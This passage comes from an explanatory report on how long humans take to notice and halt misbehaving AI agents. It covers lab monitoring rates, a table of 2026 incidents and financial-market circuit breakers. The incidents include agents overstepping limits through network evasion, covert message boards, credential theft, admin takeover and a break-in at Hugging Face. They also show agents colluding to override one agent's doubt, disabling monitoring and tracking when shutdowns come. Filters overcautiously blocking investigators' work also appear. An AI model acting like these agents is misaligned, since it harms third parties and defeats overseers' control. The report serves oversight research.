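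None of these studies isolates the effect of speed. To do that, a study would need people to supervise the same agent at different speeds while it works, with a chance to stop it before it does damage. The experiments used finished work, and the field data cover months in which models, tools and habits changed at the same time. These studies therefore can't show whether someone who catches half of an agent's errors at 50 tokens a second would catch fewer at 750, or would catch as many but too late to prevent damage.

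Researchers also haven't measured how the catch rate changes as one reviewer takes on more agents, or how well the AI reviewers that now check most of that company's code find serious faults. The errors in these studies were ordinary mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which agents hid failures by inventing files or results, but none of the user studies asked people to catch an agent doing that.

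## Monitoring records and incidents: how long it took to intervene

Several of the AI companies' own records for 2026 show when an agent did something it shouldn't have, when somebody noticed, and when the agent stopped. The gaps range from minutes to months. These records are closer to a measure of intervention time than the user studies, in which nobody was asked to stop an agent while it was working.

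### Fifteen minutes, three minutes, two and a half hours

In their report for Apollo Research, Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies publish their time-to-review-and-patch, the sum of three delays: from an agent's action to a monitor's flag, from the flag to the start of human review, and from the start of review to a fix. The third delay includes the time needed to find out what happened and to stop the agent.

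Their example is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent got around network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that. The table shows how much an agent could write in each stage if it never paused, at the two speeds used earlier. (The speed of the real agent isn't part of the example.)

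| Stage | Time | Share of the total | Tokens at 50 a second | Tokens at 750 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From action to flag | 15 minutes | 9% | 45,000 | 675,000 |
| From flag to review | 3 minutes | 2% | 9,000 | 135,000 |
| From review to stop | 150 minutes | 89% | 450,000 | 6.75 million |
| Total | 168 minutes | 100% | 504,000 | 7.56 million |

Flagging the behaviour instantly would have saved 15 of the 168 minutes, while stopping the run within five minutes of the reviewer starting to read would have saved 145. The last stage may have been long because the decision was difficult, because it took time to find someone with the authority to make it, or because the shutdown procedure was slow. Each cause would need a different remedy.

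### What people at the laboratories read

People never see most of what agents do inside the laboratories. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. Other AI software filters and summarises the flags, and people then read about 50 of the transcripts. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so Pistillo and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's agents produce 50 to 100 million a week. People therefore read at most one in a million.

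OpenAI sent between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding trajectories (each the full record of an agent's steps on a task) to people for review. Pistillo and colleagues derive this range from an account OpenAI published in March 2026. The range isn't comparable with Anthropic's share, because OpenAI's covers only coding work and counts cases sent for review, while Anthropic's counts transcripts that people read on its most-used internal platform.

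Having people read a much larger share of transcripts isn't practical. At five minutes per transcript, reading 1% of Anthropic's would take 1,000 to 2,000 full-time staff. Reading a small share would be acceptable if the monitors and filters picked out the right transcripts, but nobody has published a test of whether the whole process does this. Anthropic says it hasn't extensively evaluated its summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

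Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting known flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security does something similar by projecting fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray images. Apollo has run tests like this on the two companies' monitors, but not on their human reviewers.

Review also tends to come after the agent has finished. Anthropic says people almost always review a transcript within a week of its creation, and within a few days early in a deployment. OpenAI's monitors reportedly check a whole conversation within 30 minutes of its end. Reviews this late can reveal a pattern of bad behaviour and prevent the next case, but they can't interrupt an agent that finishes its task in 20 minutes. Some monitors block individual actions in advance, but an agent can then keep trying other routes.

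Pistillo and colleagues worry most about a sudden surge in flags. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could handle 50 a week, clearing them would take about two years. That example is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic's monitors already produce 20 times as many flags in an ordinary week, and the filters would normally pass only two or three out of 5,000 to a person. Fifty transcripts a week is also not a heavy load, since one person could read them in 25 hours at half an hour each. A backlog would form if most of the flags were genuine, which is more likely during an incident, and the company couldn't quickly add reviewers.

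### Eight incidents in 2026

The next table gives dates for incidents in which agents went beyond what their operators had allowed. Most involve OpenAI, which has published the most detailed timelines. Times are in UTC.

| Incident | Agents acted | Someone noticed | Response | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems during tests | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Up to 3 months before disclosure |
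| OpenAI's agents left each other messages on an internal server and reached the internet | From 12 May | Late May | OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July | Nearly 6 weeks after someone noticed |
| OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board | From 24 May | June | Editing stopped on 22 June | 4 weeks in all |
| OpenAI's agents gained access to a Medicare portal | June | August | OpenAI told the US government in September | About 2 months before anyone noticed |
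| OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the internal server | 26 June | 27 June | OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July | 8 days after someone noticed |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face in the week of 13 July, OpenAI on 20 July | OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July | 8 days before OpenAI's first alert |
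| OpenAI's agents took over part of its research cluster | 19 July | 12:03 that day | OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37 | 5.5 hours after the alert |
| An OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot | September | Within 15 minutes | The run ended 2.5 hours after review began | 2.5 hours after review began |

The last case was the only one in which noticing took minutes and a reviewer started work almost at once. On the research cluster, responders began stopping the runs 5.5 hours after the alert. In most of the other cases, days or weeks passed, either because nobody noticed the agents or because somebody noticed and let them continue.

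### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack grew out of tests of hacking ability that OpenAI ran on unreleased models and on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, nearly eight weeks before the company shut the tests down.

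The next warning came on 27 June. OpenAI says in its technical report that a security tool flagged unusual network activity, and that responders traced the activity to the hacking tests and found the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Such an alert may have been easy to dismiss, because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack.

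The agents kept working and overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found signs of a takeover, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. But the response leaders didn't know how significant the message board was, so they treated the problem as a security hole to patch. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, at most about a day later.

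Another 11 and a half days passed before the alert of 19 July. That alert came from the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network, not from their attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. OpenAI connected the two on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored.

On 19 July responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, the agents had read 956 stored passwords and keys by 14:43 and created an administrator account at 16:48. Responders deleted the account just over eight hours later. OpenAI had blocked new runs of the test by 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models. It then found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

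Machine speed explains little of the eight weeks. The agents would have had plenty of time even at a tenth of the pace, because people saw what the agents were doing in May and June and let the tests continue. Speed mattered more on 19 July, when each hour of delay gave the agents access to more systems.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

Hugging Face had much less time. The agents first extracted confidential data from one of its servers at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. By 00:54 on Monday, a little over 44 hours later, they were copying source code and other internal data in bulk.

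Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. Daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show that the pace was uneven. The agents took 1,135 actions on the Friday and 7,677 on the Saturday, when they averaged about one every 11 seconds.

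Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

Here speed probably did make a difference. At half the pace, the 44 hours would have become about 88, and the bulk copying would have begun late on Tuesday 14 July, when Hugging Face might already have responded. At a tenth of the pace, it would have begun on 29 July, long after Hugging Face had found the intruders. However, the pace depended on how many agents were working at once and how quickly remote servers replied, as well as how fast each agent wrote, so slower chips alone might not have changed it much.

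The agents also paused on their own. In one exchange OpenAI describes, an agent held off running code on Hugging Face's systems because it judged that this wasn't authorised. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on. Anyone watching would have had a few minutes to intervene, but even in the September case a person started reading only after 18 minutes.

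After the attack, Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events. They finished in hours, and the company says the job would usually take days. One person spending a minute on each entry would have needed seven working weeks to read the log. The analysis started slowly because the safety filters on the commercial models the company tried first couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the attack data. The company then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines.

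### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have caught the activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.

That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident using what it had learned about the agents' behaviour. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the staff who received the 27 June alert did not stop the run.

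A new rule addresses the second problem. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the 27 June alert counted as severe, they would have had to stop the run, because they had confirmed that the activity was real. On 19 July the rule would have required a pause by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored passwords.

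The September incident came after OpenAI announced the rule, and the run continued for five times as long as the rule allows. The incident may not have counted as one of the most severe alerts, but if it did, OpenAI missed its own deadline within weeks of setting it. The company is working on systems that end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert, and it eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to happen without human involvement. Automatic shutdowns would remove the 2.5-hour delay, but they would also stop some runs in which nothing was wrong.

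### Who writes the records

Almost all of these times come from the company that ran the agents. The exception is the Hugging Face attack, which the victim reconstructed from the agents' logs and OpenAI from its own systems. Both accounts place the end of the attack on 13 July. For most of the other incidents, outsiders have to trust a single account.

Companies also choose what to disclose. In the German wiki case, SiliconANGLE reports that a moderator spotted the traffic in June and began deleting it, and the agents put up backup pages. Human-like browsing from OpenAI's network first appeared on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. This suggests OpenAI staff had found out, but the public didn't learn of it until September.

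TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes the delay as concealment while the company dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it considered the case similar to misbehaviour it had already reported, and that the field has no clear standard for reporting such cases. Both accounts could be true, since a company without a firm rule can easily leave out an embarrassing case.

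What counts as an incident can also be unclear. OpenAI reports that in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into a simulated network. In one, it reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. But the agents had no explicit instructions on how they could use the open internet, which the institute considers a possible cause.

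The table of incidents therefore misrepresents typical delays. It can't include cases that nobody noticed, and companies have little reason to publish those a monitor stopped within seconds. Some agents may also escape the monitors. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report from OpenAI in which its agents launched other agents with monitoring switched off. Outside investigators can't fill all these gaps. According to the same report, most of the decisive evidence in the most extensive independent assessment of a laboratory so far was redacted.

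### What happened when trading got faster than traders

Financial markets have dealt with machines that act faster than people for much longer than AI laboratories have. Financial regulators can also demand records of the kind that AI companies share only voluntarily.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time on 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash, an automated program began selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts linked to the S&P 500 share index. The joint report by the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, found that the price of these contracts fell more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28. In the last 14 seconds of that period, high-speed trading firms bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, and ended up holding only about 200 more.

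The exchange's software then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. No person could have assessed the situation in five seconds, but the pause gave buyers time to return.

The pause didn't cover individual shares, which kept trading. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but nobody can undo the copying of private data in the same way.

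Knight Capital, an American broker, had a failure more like OpenAI's. On 1 August 2012 it began using new trading software but left old code on one of its eight servers. When the market opened, that server sent a stream of unintended orders. In 45 minutes Knight made about 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

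Machine speed made each minute expensive, but Knight had an earlier chance to prevent the loss. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the company, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, starting about an hour and a half earlier. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. During the 45 minutes, staff also made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Someone who understood the first email could have prevented the loss altogether. Trading at a tenth of the speed would still have lost Knight perhaps $46 million.

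### Do automatic halts work?

After the flash crash, American regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares and tightened the rules for halting the whole market. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 has stopped trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. A 7% fall triggered a halt on four days in March 2020, and the index did not reach the 13% threshold on any of them. On three of those days it closed below the level that had triggered the halt. The halts may have prevented a faster collapse, but there is no similar crash without halts to compare them with.

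Halts can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, pauses for individual securities took effect 1,278 times across 471 shares and funds. Traders struggled to value funds while the shares those funds held weren't trading. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and closure for the day after 7%. The market hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it was open for less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the system the next day. Investors may have pushed prices towards the limits by rushing to sell before a halt could trap them.

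An AI agent might also change its behaviour if it expects a shutdown, for example by saving its work elsewhere or hurrying to finish. On the German wiki, the agents kept pages that let them work out when their sessions were about to end. If agents can predict a shutdown rule, an operator would have to test how they respond to it as well as whether it triggers.

Exchanges can detect trouble more easily than AI laboratories can, because software can instantly check a price, which is a single public number, against a limit. A laboratory's monitor has to judge whether an agent's actions are harmful, and it will sometimes be wrong. But a mistaken pause in an internal test wastes some of one company's computing time and a reviewer's attention, whereas a mistaken market halt stops millions of people from trading. A laboratory can therefore set much tighter limits than an exchange can.
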